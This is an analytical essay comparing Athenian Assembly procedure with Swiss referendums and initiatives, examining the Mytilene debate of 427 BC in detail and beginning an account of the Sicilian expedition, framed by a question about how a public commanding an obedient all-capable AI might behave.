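# The Athenian Assembly and Swiss Direct Democracy as Records of Popular Rule

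## How Athens and Switzerland put decisions to the people

Direct democracy is government in which citizens vote on public business themselves instead of leaving it to elected representatives. Few states have practised it for long, and Athens and Switzerland have left the longest records of it. In Athens, the adult male citizens met in an open-air Assembly (*ekklesia*) through most of the fifth and fourth centuries BC. They decided on war, treaties and public money, and occasionally on whether a man should be put to death. The Swiss have an elected parliament, but since 1848 they have also voted on federal proposals. The two systems differ enough that some historians would not class them together. Hansen (1976), in *How Many Athenians Attended the Ecclesia?*, set the Swiss cantons aside as mere parts of a larger state and called Athens the only important direct democracy we know anything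 about.

Suppose a public had an AI that would obey it and could carry out any feasible order (an "all-capable servant"). Whatever the public voted for would happen. How should we expect that public to behave, judging by the longest records of direct popular rule? Critics of popular rule answer that a voting people acts on impulse, cannot stick to a policy, and follows demagogues. ("Demagogue" at first meant simply a leader of the people, and later a man who wins votes by flattery, anger or fear.) Most of their evidence comes from Athens, and the usual evidence against them comes from Switzerland. But both peoples voted under rules that did much to determine what a vote could do.

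### From the Council to the show of hands

The fullest description of Athenian procedure is the *Athenian Constitution*, a treatise attributed to Aristotle. It describes the city in the later fourth century, two or three generations after the decisions for which Athens is notorious, so some details below may not apply to the 420s.

A proposal started in the Council, which consisted of five hundred citizens chosen by lot each year, fifty from each of the ten tribes. Each tribe's fifty took a turn of thirty-five or thirty-six days as presiding officers (*prytaneis*). They convened the Council every day except holidays and the Assembly four times in their turn, making forty regular Assembly meetings a year, and they drew up the programme for both. The Assembly could vote only on questions that the Council had first considered and the presiding officers had put on the programme. A man who carried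 a motion in breach of this rule could be prosecuted for an illegal proposal, a charge that Athenians came to use against decrees of every sort.

Each of the four meetings had its own business. At the principal meeting, the people confirmed or removed the magistrates in office and reviewed the corn supply and the defence of the country, and anyone who wanted to impeach an official did so. A second meeting was for petitioners, and any man could lay down an olive branch and speak to the people on any matter, public or private. The other two dealt with everything else, with fixed places on the agenda for religion, embassies and secular affairs.

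According to Cornell College's *Ariadne*, an Assembly meeting opened with a prayer and a libation. The herald then read out the Council's draft and, if the meeting wanted a debate, asked who wished to speak. Any citizen could go up to the platform and make his own proposal, but mostly trained speakers did. Thousands of men therefore voted on what a few practised persuaders put to them, and the charge of demagoguery stems from that imbalance.

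After the speeches the citizens voted by raising their hands, and the majority won. In the fifth century the presiding officers, who all came from one tribe, chaired the meeting; by Aristotle's time nine chairmen, drawn by lot from the other nine tribes, judged the result. They judged it by eye because, as Hansen points out, nobody can count six thousand raised hands precisely. The Assembly passed decrees (*psephismata*). Athens began to distinguish general, lasting laws (*nomoi*) from decrees only after 403 BC, and it made those laws by a slower procedure.

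### The six thousand, and everyone else

Modern accounts usually put attendance at the Athenian Assembly at about 6,000. Older handbooks guessed that two or three thousand people came to an ordinary meeting, and 6,000 only to a rare "plenary assembly" held for great occasions. Hansen argued that modern historians had invented the plenary assembly.

His evidence is three fourth-century laws under which a decision counted only if at least 6,000 citizens voted on it by ballot. One covered permission to ask for a reprieve or for relief from a debt to the state, another permission to propose a law about a named person, and the third the grant of citizenship to a foreigner. Having men file past an urn to vote kept a motion's supporters from voting twice to reach the quorum. On a show of hands, if 5,000 men turned up and 4,000 of them favoured a motion, 1,000 of the supporters could raise their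 hands again with the opponents, and the chairmen would see 4,000 against 2,000 and declare the quorum met.

The citizenship law is the main evidence that ordinary meetings of the Assembly drew 6,000 people. Hansen counted some sixty people who became citizens by decree between 368 and 322 BC, and thought the true number was over a hundred and probably several hundred. The Assembly had to ratify each grant at its next meeting, before debate began, and could ratify only one at a time. The men who voted for a grant often could not know whether the next meeting would be a principal one, and in two cases it certainly was not. Hansen reasoned that Athenians would hardly have kept such a rule unless they could count on the required 6,000 at an ordinary meeting.

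The ground gives a ceiling. The Assembly normally met on the Pnyx, a hillside west of the Acropolis, where archaeologists have measured the seating area. Hansen allowed 0.4 square metres a man, on the advice of two architects:

| Period of the Pnyx | Area in square metres | Most citizens it could seat |
|---|---|---|
| about 500 to 400 BC | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| about 400 to 330 BC | 2,600 or 3,200, depending on where the platform stood | 6,500 or 8,000 |
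| after about 330 BC | 5,550 | 13,400 |

This makes 6,000 a decent estimate of normal attendance in the fourth century, but for the fifth century it is only the most that would fit. Hansen himself refused to apply the quorum laws to that earlier period, which leaves two literary passages as evidence. In 411 BC, envoys of an oligarchic coup told the Athenian fleet that campaigns abroad had always kept attendance below 5,000, a claim that served their cause. In a comedy, Aristophanes showed a farmer alone on the Pnyx while his fellow citizens dodged a rope dipped in red dye in the marketplace. An ancient commentator explains that anyone marked by the rope paid a fine. Both passages come from wartime and neither is impartial, but both suggest that attendance was low. Athens began paying citizens to attend only after 403 BC, when, according to Aristotle, the presiding officers had already tried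 many other ways to bring people in. The pay began at one obol and rose to three, and later to a drachma (six obols), or nine obols for a principal meeting. The fifth-century Assembly, which is the one with the bad reputation, offered no pay, and much of the time many citizens were away with the army or the fleet.

Even when full, the Pnyx, the hill where the Assembly met, held a minority of the citizens. Saxonhouse (2013), in *Athenian Democracy*, puts 6,000 at a third or a quarter of the men entitled to attend. A decree was in theory the decision of all the Athenians, though only the men who attended that day voted on it. A meeting the next day could draw a partly different group.

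Citizens were a minority of the people who lived under the decrees. Women could not vote, though by Aristotle's account a man could be a citizen only if both his parents were. Slaves could not vote either, nor could resident foreigners, who paid taxes to the city and fought in its wars. At eighteen a young man came before the members of his deme, or local district, who voted under oath on his age and birth. If they decided that he was not free-born and he lost his appeal in court, the state sold him as a slave. If they accepted him, he did two years of garrison duty and then took his place among the citizens.

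Athenians argued at least once over who could be a citizen when the existing limits were hard to defend. In 403 BC Thrasybulus, who had led the exiles back to overthrow an oligarchy, proposed giving citizenship to everyone who had joined in the return from Piraeus, the port of Athens, including some slaves. A colleague named Archinus prosecuted him for making an illegal proposal, and Aristotle commends Archinus for doing so.

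### Three ways to a Swiss vote

Swiss voters receive their federal ballot papers by post well ahead of polling day and fill them in at home. Turnout is usually between 40 and 50 per cent, according to Le News. Only men could vote federally until 1971, as a later section discusses. A federal question can reach the voters by three routes, which Swissinfo's *How Swiss direct democracy works* traces to 1848, 1874 and 1891. The thresholds given here are current.

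The oldest of the Swiss procedures is the mandatory referendum. When parliament wants to amend the constitution, or to join an organisation such as the European Union or NATO, it must hold a popular vote, and no one has to collect signatures to trigger it. To pass, the proposal needs a double majority, which means more than half of the votes cast nationwide and a majority in more than half of the cantons, the member states of the federation. The cantonal requirement gives small cantons influence out of proportion to their populations. In 2013 an article on family policy won 54.3 per cent of the vote but failed because too few cantons approved it.

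Ordinary laws, by contrast, take effect in most cases without a popular vote once parliament has passed them. Since 1874, opponents have been able to force a vote by gathering signatures, and today they need 50,000 valid ones within 100 days. This optional referendum requires only a majority of voters, with no count by canton, which can decide the outcome. Maternity leave became law in 2004 although most cantons had voted against it. Over the twentieth century, opponents used the optional referendum against roughly 6 per cent of legislative proposals, so the people have voted on only a small part of parliament's work, selected by those who objected strongly enough to gather the signatures.

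Those two routes let the people respond to parliament's decisions. The popular initiative, which voters approved in 1891, lets them propose changes to the constitution. A committee drafts an amendment and has eighteen months to collect 100,000 signatures. Parliament then debates the text and accepts it, rejects it or makes a counter-proposal. If the counter-proposal is direct, both texts go on the ballot, and voters also mark which they would prefer. An indirect counter-proposal is an ordinary act of parliament on the same subject. The act comes into force if the committee withdraws the initiative or voters reject it, unless voters defeat the act in an optional referendum. The committee can make its withdrawal conditional, so that the initiative still goes to a vote if the act is defeated. An initiative also needs the double majority to pass. Only two initiatives, in 1955 and 2020, have won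 a majority of voters but not of cantons.

An Athenian could hear a proposal for the first time in the morning, listen to the speeches and help make it binding the same day. A Swiss initiative takes years to reach the ballot, and by then parliament has debated it and the government has advised the public how to vote. But a Swiss voter can cast a ballot without ever hearing the other side speak.

### The case from Athens, and Grote's reply

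Criticism of Athenian democracy began in Athens itself. Jones, in *With a Bit More Democracy We Might Hang Mr Howard*, quotes Plato's picture of a democracy in which teachers fear their pupils and even the donkeys take liberties. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review's 1995 discussion of Jennifer Roberts's *Athens on Trial*, the vast majority of those who wrote about the democracy over the past two millennia reviled it.

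James Madison made an argument against very large assemblies that people still quote. He was defending the draft constitution of the United States, not long after Shays' Rebellion, an armed rising in Massachusetts, had made him and his allies fear the effects of too much democracy. In *The Federalist 55* (February 1788), written under the pen name Publius, he discussed how large a house of representatives should be. Too few members can conspire, he wrote, and sixty or seventy may deserve more trust than six or seven. But he argued that it does not follow that six or seven hundred would deserve still more, and that at six or seven thousand the reasoning is reversed, because passion always overcomes reason in a very numerous assembly. Even if every citizen had been a Socrates, he wrote, "every Athenian assembly would still have been a mob."

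This argument is about both size and crowds, and it is a strong one if true, because better citizens would not help. But a public that votes by post can be large without ever assembling. In *The Federalist 63*, Madison granted that people spread over a wide region catch violent passions less easily than the crowded inhabitants of a small one. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed this essay, but scholars generally attribute it to Madison.) He warned, however, that the same distance would leave them exposed for longer to falsehoods spread by self-interested men. On this view, a scattered public takes longer both to go wrong and to recover. Swiss votes are about as good a test of this view as anyone is likely to find.

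Madison wrote the essay mainly to defend a senate. He argued that a people will sometimes call for measures it will soon regret, because it is angry, sees an illicit advantage, or has listened to artful men. At such moments, a small and respected body should delay the decision until reason returns. The "cool and deliberate sense of the community" ought to prevail in the end, he thought, and in free governments would. Athens had no such safeguard, so its people were reproached for voting the same man hemlock one day and a statue the next.

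Madison's mention of hemlock refers to Socrates, whom the Athenians put to death in 399 BC. But a jury court condemned him after a trial, and the Assembly never voted on the matter. Athens also had a preparatory council with the sole right to bring proposals before the people, as Madison acknowledged. The Council could keep a question off the agenda, but it could not delay a decree that the Assembly had already passed. Madison's argument depends on this narrower gap. Whether the gap did the damage he supposed has to be judged from individual cases, by looking at what delay there was and what came of it.

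Madison was repeating what every educated man had read. *George Grote and the ancient Greeks* (2000), a review of a book by Kyriacos Demetriou, notes that every Greek history before Grote's had described the democracy as more or less turbulent and faction-ridden, at the mercy of its orators, and inconsistent in its policy and justice. George Grote, an English banker and Radical politician, reversed much of this judgment in his *History of Greece*, published between 1846 and 1856.

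George Grote defended even Cleon, the politician whom Thucydides and Aristophanes had made the model of the bad demagogue. Whedbee (2004), in *Reclaiming Rhetorical Democracy*, treats this defence as the hard test of Grote's belief in popular government and popular oratory. Grote held that Athens needed its demagogues as a counterweight to its oligarchs, since somebody had to accuse powerful men in public. Marcaccini, in *Democracy and Empire in Athens in George Grote's 'History of Greece'*, reports that Grote credited popular sovereignty with ending the struggles between factions, and the popular courts with keeping the richest and strongest from taking power. The same courts helped Athens govern its subject cities, an arrangement Grote likened to the British Empire.

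Grote, like Madison, had a political cause. He was an English Radical who wanted wider popular government at home, so he had good reason to find that it had worked in Athens. The two men relied largely on the same ancient authors and disagreed about how far to believe those authors.

### How far to trust the record

For two of the three Athenian decisions that critics cite most often, the main source is Thucydides, an Athenian general whom the city exiled during the war he describes. He presents long speeches as direct quotations, but they are not transcripts. He says he aimed to give the general sense of what each occasion most required of the speaker. Stone (2022), in *Four Fallacies*, a study of democratic decision-making in Thucydides, doubts that anyone in the Assembly ever sounded like that; the prose is so convoluted that an ancient critic complained that few readers could follow it.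 Stone would still use the speeches as evidence of what could plausibly have appealed to an Athenian audience. That seems fair, though they reflect Thucydides' idea of that audience. His reports that a vote took place or a fleet sailed are more reliable, since thousands of people then living could have contradicted him.

Stone observes that Thucydides hides nearly all of the backstage politics, and most of the institutions, behind scenes of a speaker and a crowd. A reader who knew only his account would hardly guess how much the Council had done before the Assembly met. This makes the Assembly look more volatile than it may have been, and more dependent on whoever spoke last. Thomas Hobbes, who translated the work, concluded that Thucydides liked democracy least of all forms of government, and few scholars have disagreed. Stone does disagree, because he thinks Thucydides dwelt on particular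 errors in the belief that a democracy could have avoided them.

Most of the other authors whose work survives were critical of the democracy in some way. In his treatise, Aristotle blames demagogues for the worst mistakes of the naval empire. But he approves of the transfer of judicial power from the Council to the people at large, reasoning that small bodies are easier to corrupt. He also says that the democrats restored to power in 403 BC behaved better than victorious democrats did elsewhere. They kept an amnesty and used public money to repay what the defeated oligarchs had borrowed from Sparta to fight them. Aristotle's praise carries some weight because he had such a low opinion of demagogues.

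The most awkward gap in the Athenian record is the Assembly's ordinary business. If the Assembly met during the Peloponnesian War (431 to 404 BC) at about the later rate of forty times a year, it held about a thousand regular meetings, of which historians have narrated a small fraction. Nobody wrote accounts of the routine meetings at which the people heard embassies and approved the corn supply. Some of the decisions survive because the Athenians had them inscribed in stone, but the inscriptions seldom record who spoke against a motion or whether anyone came to regret it. The Swiss have counted every federal vote since 1848, including the routine ones, so we can ask how often voters reversed themselves or accepted a bad proposal. From the Athenian record we can learn that an assembly once did such a thing, and sometimes how it happened, but we cannot calculate how often from three famous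 disasters.

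## Mytilene, 427 BC: a death sentence reversed the next day

In the summer of 427 BC the Athenian Assembly voted to kill every man in Mytilene, an allied city that had rebelled, and the next day it voted to spare most of them. Critics cite the episode as evidence that the Assembly was both impulsive and fickle. These criticisms are in tension, because anyone who thinks the first vote was an atrocity should be glad that the Assembly reversed it. Nearly everything we know about those two days comes from Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (translated by C. F. Smith, 1919).

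### The revolt and the first vote

Mytilene was the chief city of Lesbos, a large island off the coast of Asia Minor. Most of Athens' allies paid tribute and had no fleet, but Mytilene had kept its own ships and its independence, under a government of wealthy men. These men had wanted to leave the alliance even before the war, but Sparta would not take them. According to the text in Trumbull (2007), *The Revolt of Mytilene, 428-427 B.C*, they were still waiting for walls, ships, archers and grain in 428 when they had to revolt early because hostile neighbours and some of their own citizens had informed Athens of their plans.

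The Athenians sent a fleet, and in the autumn a thousand heavy infantry under the general Paches, who walled the city in. To pay for the siege they taxed themselves two hundred talents, the first time they had raised such a levy. Sparta sent some forty ships, which travelled slowly. When food ran short in Mytilene, the Spartan officer Salaethus gave heavy armour to the common people for an attack on the besiegers. Once armed, the people stopped obeying orders and told the government to bring out the grain and share it, or they would make their own terms with Athens. The government hurriedly surrendered to Paches, who agreed to let Mytilene send envoys to plead its case and not to kill, enslave or imprison anyone until they returned.

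Paches sent Salaethus to Athens, along with the Mytileneans he thought responsible. The Athenians killed Salaethus at once, although he offered to have the Spartans lift their siege of Plataea, a loyal Athenian ally. Then they voted to execute the prisoners and all the other adult men of Mytilene, and to enslave the women and children. They were angry that a privileged ally had rebelled, and angrier still that an enemy fleet had crossed the Aegean to help, which suggested that the revolt had long been planned. They sent a ship to Paches with the orders.

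By the next morning many Athenians regretted the decision. Thucydides reports that the Mytilenean envoys and their Athenian friends asked the authorities to put the question to the vote again, and that the authorities agreed more readily because they could see that most citizens wanted to reconsider. Historians disagree about whether reopening a vote was lawful, but *Demos, Ekklesia, and Dikasterion* (2010) cites Mytilene as an attested case of one session overturning another's decree.

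### Cleon's case for keeping the decree

Cleon, who had carried the motion on the first day, spoke to defend it. He argued that a democracy cannot run an empire. Athenians live together without fear or plotting, so they forget that their allies are unwilling subjects who obey only because Athens is strong. In his view, a city does better with bad laws that it never changes than with good laws that have no authority, and ordinary men who do not think themselves wiser than the laws usually manage public affairs better than clever men who want to win every argument. He warned that delay helps the guilty because it blunts the victim's anger. Anyone who spoke up for Mytilene, he said, must be showing off or taking bribes. He blamed the Athenians for encouraging such men by treating debates as shows and judging plans by the wit of their advocates.

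Cleon argued that Mytilene had no excuse for revolting, because Athens had never oppressed it. He said the common people had joined the attack and deserved the same punishment as their rulers. He warned that if Athens treated willing rebels no worse than those the enemy had forced to revolt, every ally would rebel on the slightest pretext, since success would bring freedom and failure only a light punishment. He concluded that killing the men was both just and useful.

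An obvious weakness in Cleon's argument about laws is that he was defending a decree one day old. McDonagh (2013), in *Thucydides' Mytilenean Debate*, calls this an equivocation, because Athenians already recognised the difference between a law and a decree even if they did not yet make them by different procedures. Harris (2013), in *How to Address the Athenian Assembly*, suggests more charitably that the "law" may have been the general rule that allies had no right to revolt, which Athens had already enforced against Naxos, Thasos and others. But Athens had punished those cities by taking away their independence, or their walls, ships and land, and had not killed all their men, so Cleon's own motion was inconsistent with how Athens had enforced the rule.

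Cleon's principle that a city should stand by its decisions is easier to defend than his use of it. If a people reopens every vote, neither its allies nor its enemies will believe its promises or threats. But at Mytilene, a mistaken massacre would have been much worse than mistaken mercy, because Athens could not undo a massacre, whereas it had an army in the city and could have punished the Mytileneans later.

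Cleon attacked clever speech in a clever speech full of balanced antitheses, and McDonagh calls him a hypocrite for it. That does not make him wrong, since the Assembly had just followed a gifted speaker, Cleon himself, into a decision it regretted by morning. Harris does more damage to Cleon's case by showing that he argued like a prosecutor in an Athenian court, who would stir up anger, insist that the crime was deliberate and tell the jury to feel no pity. But a prosecutor asked jurors to judge a particular defendant on a particular charge, while Cleon wanted one verdict on a whole city, including people who had helped to end the revolt.

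### Diodotus's case for sparing the city

Diodotus, who appears nowhere else in the historical record, had spoken hardest against the decree on the first day. He answered that haste and anger are the worst obstacles to good judgment. He argued that people can plan for an uncertain future only by discussing it, and that a man who accuses his opponents of taking bribes is trying to frighten them into silence. He also complained that the Assembly punished speakers for advice that turned out badly but never punished itself for taking it. If speakers and voters suffered alike, he said, the voters would judge more calmly.

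Diodotus then set justice aside, arguing that the Assembly was not a court. However guilty the Mytileneans were, he said, he would not ask for their deaths unless Athens benefited, and he gave three reasons why it would not.

His first reason was that terror does not deter. Over time, cities had probably extended the death penalty to more and more crimes, yet people still committed them, because hope and greed drove them on and luck sometimes rewarded them. Whole cities were even harder to deter, since they gambled for freedom or empire, and each man overrated his own strength in a crowd. No city had ever revolted expecting to fail. Second, he argued that a city whose revolt is failing will surrender if it can still make terms, while it has money left to pay an indemnity and tribute. If it expects a massacre either way, it will hold out to the end, and Athens will pay for a long siege and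 capture a ruin. Lastly, he claimed that the common people in every allied city were friendly to Athens. If the Athenians killed them along with the oligarchs, the people would side with the oligarchs next time.

Diodotus's claim about terror proves less than he wanted. That some men commit capital crimes shows that the death penalty does not deter everyone, but not how many it does deter, because nobody can count crimes that were never committed. His argument about sieges is much better, because it relies on no theory of human nature, only on the assumption that besieged people compare surrender with holding out. Mytilene had just surrendered on a promise that the Athenians would kill nobody before its envoys had pleaded for it.

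Neither speaker accurately described how friendly the common people were to Athens. Cleon said that everyone had attacked Athens, while Diodotus said that the people had nothing to do with the revolt. McDonagh points out that the people threatened to hand over the city only if the government refused to share the grain, so they would presumably have kept fighting if they had been fed. Harris replies in effect that Thucydides' narrative still places the main responsibility on a minority, probably the upper class. It seems that the common people helped Athens by refusing to fight, but did so because they were hungry.

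Diodotus did not keep justice out of his speech as completely as he promised. Harris notes that he told the Athenians they would commit a crime if they killed their benefactors, an appeal to justice that many commentators have missed. But Diodotus also said that even if the people were guilty, Athens should pretend not to notice. This argument from expediency protects people only as long as they are useful, and McDonagh is uneasy about it because the Athenians used the same kind of argument eleven years later when they killed the men of Melos.

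In the oddest passage of his speech, Diodotus said that Athenians were so quick to suspect a speaker's motives that plain good advice had become as suspect as bad. A good adviser therefore had to lie to be believed, just as the advocate of a monstrous measure had to deceive the people to win them over. His listeners might have wondered what he was lying about, since he called his own advice good. The rhetorician Michael Leff thought that Diodotus was hiding a decent motive behind his talk of interest, and judged his speech as deceptive as Cleon's. *The Mytilene Debate* (2002) defends Diodotus against Leff on the grounds that Cleon had said only pity could explain a reprieve, and Diodotus answered with reasons that a sensible Athenian could weigh. McDonagh suspects that Diodotus lied about the common people's loyalty. That is the most likely lie, because his case relied on their loyalty and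 the facts only half supported it.

Even so, Diodotus was describing Athens at a bad moment, minutes after Cleon had told the audience that anyone who opposed him must have been bribed. He gave no reason to think that good advisers must lie everywhere. Where they must, voters may reach a sound decision without learning why it was sound, which leaves them no better prepared for the next one.

### The second vote and the second ship

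Other men also spoke, but Thucydides gives only these two speeches in his *History of the Peloponnesian War*. He writes that the show of hands was about equal and that Diodotus won. In a crowd of 6,000, a majority of 50.5 per cent would have been a lead of sixty hands, which officials judging by eye could easily have missed.

The Athenians sent a second trireme at once, about a day and a night after the first. The Mytilenean envoys stocked it with wine and barley, and promised the crew large rewards if they arrived in time. The men ate barley meal kneaded with oil and wine as they rowed, and slept in turns. They met no contrary wind, and the first crew was in no hurry on such an errand. The first trireme still arrived before them, and Paches had read the decree and was about to carry it out when the second put in.

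Athens punished the survivors harshly. It pulled down the walls, took the fleet and divided the land of Lesbos, except that of loyal Methymna, into 3,000 lots. It set aside 300 for the gods and assigned the rest to Athenians. The Lesbians went on farming the land and paid two minae a year for each lot, which came to ninety talents a year on the 2,700 Athenian lots. This income supports Diodotus's point that Athens would get more revenue by sparing its subjects than by killing them.

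On Cleon's motion, the Athenians still killed the prisoners whom Paches had sent to Athens, and Thucydides mentions no trial. Diodotus had asked the Assembly to take its time judging them and to let the other Mytileneans live. *The dikê of Diodotus* finds something "grotesquely sinister" in this offer, as though he were compensating the Athenians for the massacre they had given up.

The manuscripts give the number of dead as slightly more than a thousand. A footnote in Smith's edition of the *History of the Peloponnesian War* reports the objection that a thousand is too many for the scene at the surrender, when the chief plotters took refuge at the altars. The German editor Julius Steup proposed thirty instead. A copyist could easily have confused the two numbers, because Greek scribes could write 1,000 as an alpha and 30 as a lambda, and the capitals (Α and Λ) look alike. Holzapfel described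 a wider dispute in the *Rheinisches Museum* in 1882. Müller-Strübing had argued that the passage was a later insertion, one critic would change only the numeral, and Wilamowitz-Möllendorff rejected Müller-Strübing's conclusions without trying to refute them. As *III. The Text* (2016) points out, numbers cause more trouble than anything else in the text of Thucydides.

Still, Paches had sent to Athens not only the men from the altars but anyone else he thought involved, so the prisoners must have outnumbered the suppliants. Harris accepts the figure of a thousand, which seems the safer choice. It means that even the more merciful decision led to one of the larger mass executions of the war.

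### Whether the voters changed their minds

Thucydides attributes the reversal to repentance, but in an evenly divided city, the result of a vote can change because some of the people attending are different, even if no one changes his mind.

An invented example gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Suppose that 6,000 of 30,000 citizens attend, that every citizen is equally likely to come, and that 50.5 per cent of all citizens want to spare Mytilene. The share among those present will vary around 50.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of

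√(0.505 × 0.495 ÷ 6,000 × 24,000 ÷ 29,999) ≈ 0.0058,

or 0.58 percentage points. (The last fraction is there because the meeting is a fifth of the whole citizen body, which makes it more representative than 6,000 people from a huge population.) The majority side loses when its share at the meeting falls half a point below the average. Half a point is 0.87 standard deviations, and a drop that large happens about 19 per cent of the time. Two meetings drawn separately in this way disagree when one goes each way, so the chance is 2 × 0.19 × 0.81, or about 31 per cent.

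| Share of all citizens in favour | Chance that a meeting votes against | Chance that two meetings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 50.5 per cent | 19 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 51 per cent | 4 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 52 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 0.05 per cent |

So chance matters a great deal when the city is evenly split, but hardly at all once one side has 52 per cent.

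Real attendance was not random. At a day's notice, a man from the city or the port could come much more easily than a farmer from Marathon. Anyone serving with Paches missed both meetings. Those who cared most were the most likely to come, and after a night of regret they may well have been the decree's opponents. Politicians also worked to bring in their supporters. *Political activity in classical Athens* (Rhodes, 2013) opens with the historian M. I. Finley's remark that only a naive observer could think Pericles came to a vital meeting armed with nothing but his brains, charisma and oratory. The envoys' Athenian friends had good reason to gather supporters overnight. But many men probably attended on both days, which would have made the two meetings more alike than two random draws.

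The 31 per cent is therefore not an estimate of what happened in 427. Thucydides does not give the margin of the first vote, and if Cleon won it easily, a change in who attended cannot explain the reversal. The authorities also noticed the change of mood before the second assembly met. Many Athenians probably did change their minds, but the second vote was so close that the result could still have depended on who attended.

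### Cleon and the charge of demagoguery

Thucydides introduces Cleon as the most violent of the citizens and the one with by far the most influence over the people. Aristophanes, in his comedy *Knights* (424 BC), portrayed him as a slave who flatters and robs his master, a foolish old man called Demos, or "the People". Both men had reason to dislike him. Cleon had taken legal action against Aristophanes over an earlier play, and a late ancient biography of Thucydides blames Cleon for the historian's exile.

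Harris argues that the parody must rest on Cleon's real behaviour, and quotes an earlier scholar, Antony Andrewes, as saying that nobody can make a successful comedy out of nothing. This is reasonable, since an audience has to recognise the man it is laughing at. Cleon probably did shout, accuse people and drag rivals into court. But that does not mean he harmed the city. *Knights* won first prize, and soon afterwards the Athenians elected Cleon general, so they evidently wanted him in office even though they found him ridiculous.

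Cleon's speech on Mytilene fits only part of the usual definition of a demagogue. He tried to keep his listeners angry, but he did not flatter them. He called them slaves to the pleasure of the ear and unfit to rule an empire. Pericles, the leader Thucydides most admired, had also scolded the Athenians, and Cleon's speech repeatedly echoes his. McDonagh takes the echoes as a way of showing how far politics had sunk since Pericles died. Stone thinks Pericles was partly to blame, because people who had trusted one man with nearly royal authority had little practice in judging his successors. That is plausible but very hard to test, since Pericles died of the plague two years before the debate and the war had changed much else in Athens.

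Finley went further in "Athenian Demagogues" (1962), arguing that such leaders were a structural part of the system. Athens had no political parties and no government in the modern sense. A leader held no post that obliged the Assembly to follow him, so he had to win each vote in person against anyone who chose to oppose him. If his policy failed, he could face a fine, exile or death. Somebody had to gather the facts and propose a course of action, and Finley concluded that the democracy could not have worked without demagogues, among whom he counted Pericles. He wanted to judge each demagogue by his achievements, not his manners.

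Finley's argument explains why Athens would always have had somebody like Cleon, but it does not make Cleon's advice any better. His record was mixed. In 425 he promised to capture a force of Spartans trapped on the island of Sphacteria within twenty days, which Thucydides thought mad, and he did it. At Mytilene he would have killed thousands of people and lost Athens the city's revenue. Finley's argument applies just as well to Diodotus, who was doing the same job. Athens relied on one persuasive speaker to counter another, and this worked in 427 only because the assembly debated the question a second time.

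### Scione and Melos

In the next eleven years the Athenians twice passed a similar sentence and carried it out. In 423 BC Scione, a city in northern Greece, defected to the Spartans just as Athens and Sparta were agreeing to a truce. The Athenians were furious, and on Cleon's motion they voted to capture the city and put its people to death. Scione held out until the summer of 421. Athens then killed the adult men and enslaved the women and children.

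Haste cannot explain Scione's fate, because the Athenians had two years to reconsider, and the peace they made with Sparta in 421 expressly left them free to decide what to do with the city. Cleon could not have held them to the decision, because he had died in battle the year before. Thucydides does not mention anyone asking for a second vote. Diodotus would have predicted the long siege, since the city had nothing to gain by surrendering, though Scione might have held out as long anyway.

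Melos was a small island that had refused to join the Athenian alliance. In 416 BC Athens sent a force there with envoys, who told the Melian leaders that justice applies only between equals in power and advised them to submit. The Melians refused, but surrendered after a siege. The Athenians killed the men, enslaved the women and children, and sent five hundred settlers. Thucydides reports no debate in the Assembly over the killings, though Plutarch, writing some five centuries later, says that the politician Alcibiades spoke in favour of them. In Stone's reading, the Athenians were so sure of their superior reason that they could not take the Melians' hopes seriously. If he is right, they erred at Melos by trusting cold calculation too much, which is nearly the opposite of their mistake on the first day of the Mytilene debate in 427.

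Other kinds of government also ordered mass executions. In the same summer as the Mytilene debate, Plataea surrendered to the Spartans, who sent five judges. The judges asked each prisoner whether he had done Sparta any service in the war, and had him killed when he could not say yes. At least two hundred Plataeans and twenty-five Athenians were killed without a vote by any popular assembly, and the women were enslaved. Six years later Athens gave the land of Scione to the surviving Plataeans.

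Under the terms of their surrender, the Mytileneans had envoys in Athens on the morning after the vote, and the envoys had Athenian friends who could go to the authorities for them. Neither Scione nor Melos is known to have had this advantage.

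## The Sicilian expedition, 415–413 BC

In the winter when Melos surrendered, the Athenians began planning to conquer Sicily. Within three years they had lost two fleets and two armies there. A second debate had saved the city of Mytilene, but the second debate on Sicily more than doubled the force that Athens put at risk. The evidence again comes mainly from Thucydides' *The Peloponnesian War*. He was in exile by then and had to rely on people who had heard the speeches.

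### Egesta's silver

Egesta, a city in western Sicily, was at war with its neighbour Selinus over marriage and disputed territory. Selinus had won the support of Syracuse, the most powerful city on the island, and Egesta was losing. Its envoys reminded the Athenians of an old alliance and warned that if Syracuse came to control Sicily, it would one day help the Spartans bring down the Athenian empire. They also said that Egesta would pay for the war.

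Thucydides thought the alliance was a pretext and that the Athenians wanted all of Sicily. He adds that most of them did not know how large the island was or how many people lived there, and did not realise that they were starting a war almost as big as the one against Sparta and its allies. This seems exaggerated, since Athenian fleets had fought in Sicily from 427 to 424 and thousands of rowers had come home able to describe it. But a rower could know the harbours well and still not know how many cavalry Syracuse could field.

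Before committing itself, the Assembly sent envoys to check whether Egesta had the money it claimed and how the war was going. The *History of the Peloponnesian War* describes how the Egestaeans fooled them. They took the envoys to the temple of Aphrodite at Eryx and showed them bowls, ladles and censers whose silver made them look far more valuable than they were. Private hosts also gave dinners for the ships' crews, and each set out the same gold and silver cups, some of them from neighbouring towns, as if they were his own. The sailors went home talking about the riches they had seen.

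In the spring of 415 the envoys returned with sixty talents of silver, a month's pay for sixty ships, and reported that there was plenty more. The Assembly voted to send the sixty ships. When the fleet reached Italy, the generals learned that Egesta could produce only thirty talents. That would have paid sixty ships for about two weeks, and the 134 warships that sailed for less than a week. The Athenians had been right to ask for an inspection, but the inspectors let their hosts decide what they saw, and it seems nobody weighed the plate or counted any coin.

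The Assembly appointed three generals, Alcibiades, Nicias and Lamachus, and gave them full powers and loose instructions. They were to help Egesta, restore the city of Leontini if the war went well, and settle everything else in Sicily as they thought best for Athens, which could mean almost anything, including conquest.

### Nicias asks for a second vote

Five days later the Assembly met again to decide how to equip the ships. Nicias, a cautious man who had negotiated the peace of 421 with Sparta, had not wanted the command. He used the meeting to argue against the expedition.

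Nicias made a good case against the expedition. He said that the peace existed in name only, and that the Spartans would attack as soon as Athens suffered a serious defeat. Athens had still not recovered its rebellious subjects in Thrace, yet it was rushing to avenge wrongs done to others. Even if it conquered Sicily, it could not easily rule so many people so far away. He also thought that Egesta had exaggerated the danger from Syracuse. A Syracusan empire would hardly help the Spartans destroy the Athenian one, because the Spartans might then do the same to Syracuse. He thought the Greeks of Sicily would fear Athens most if it stayed away.

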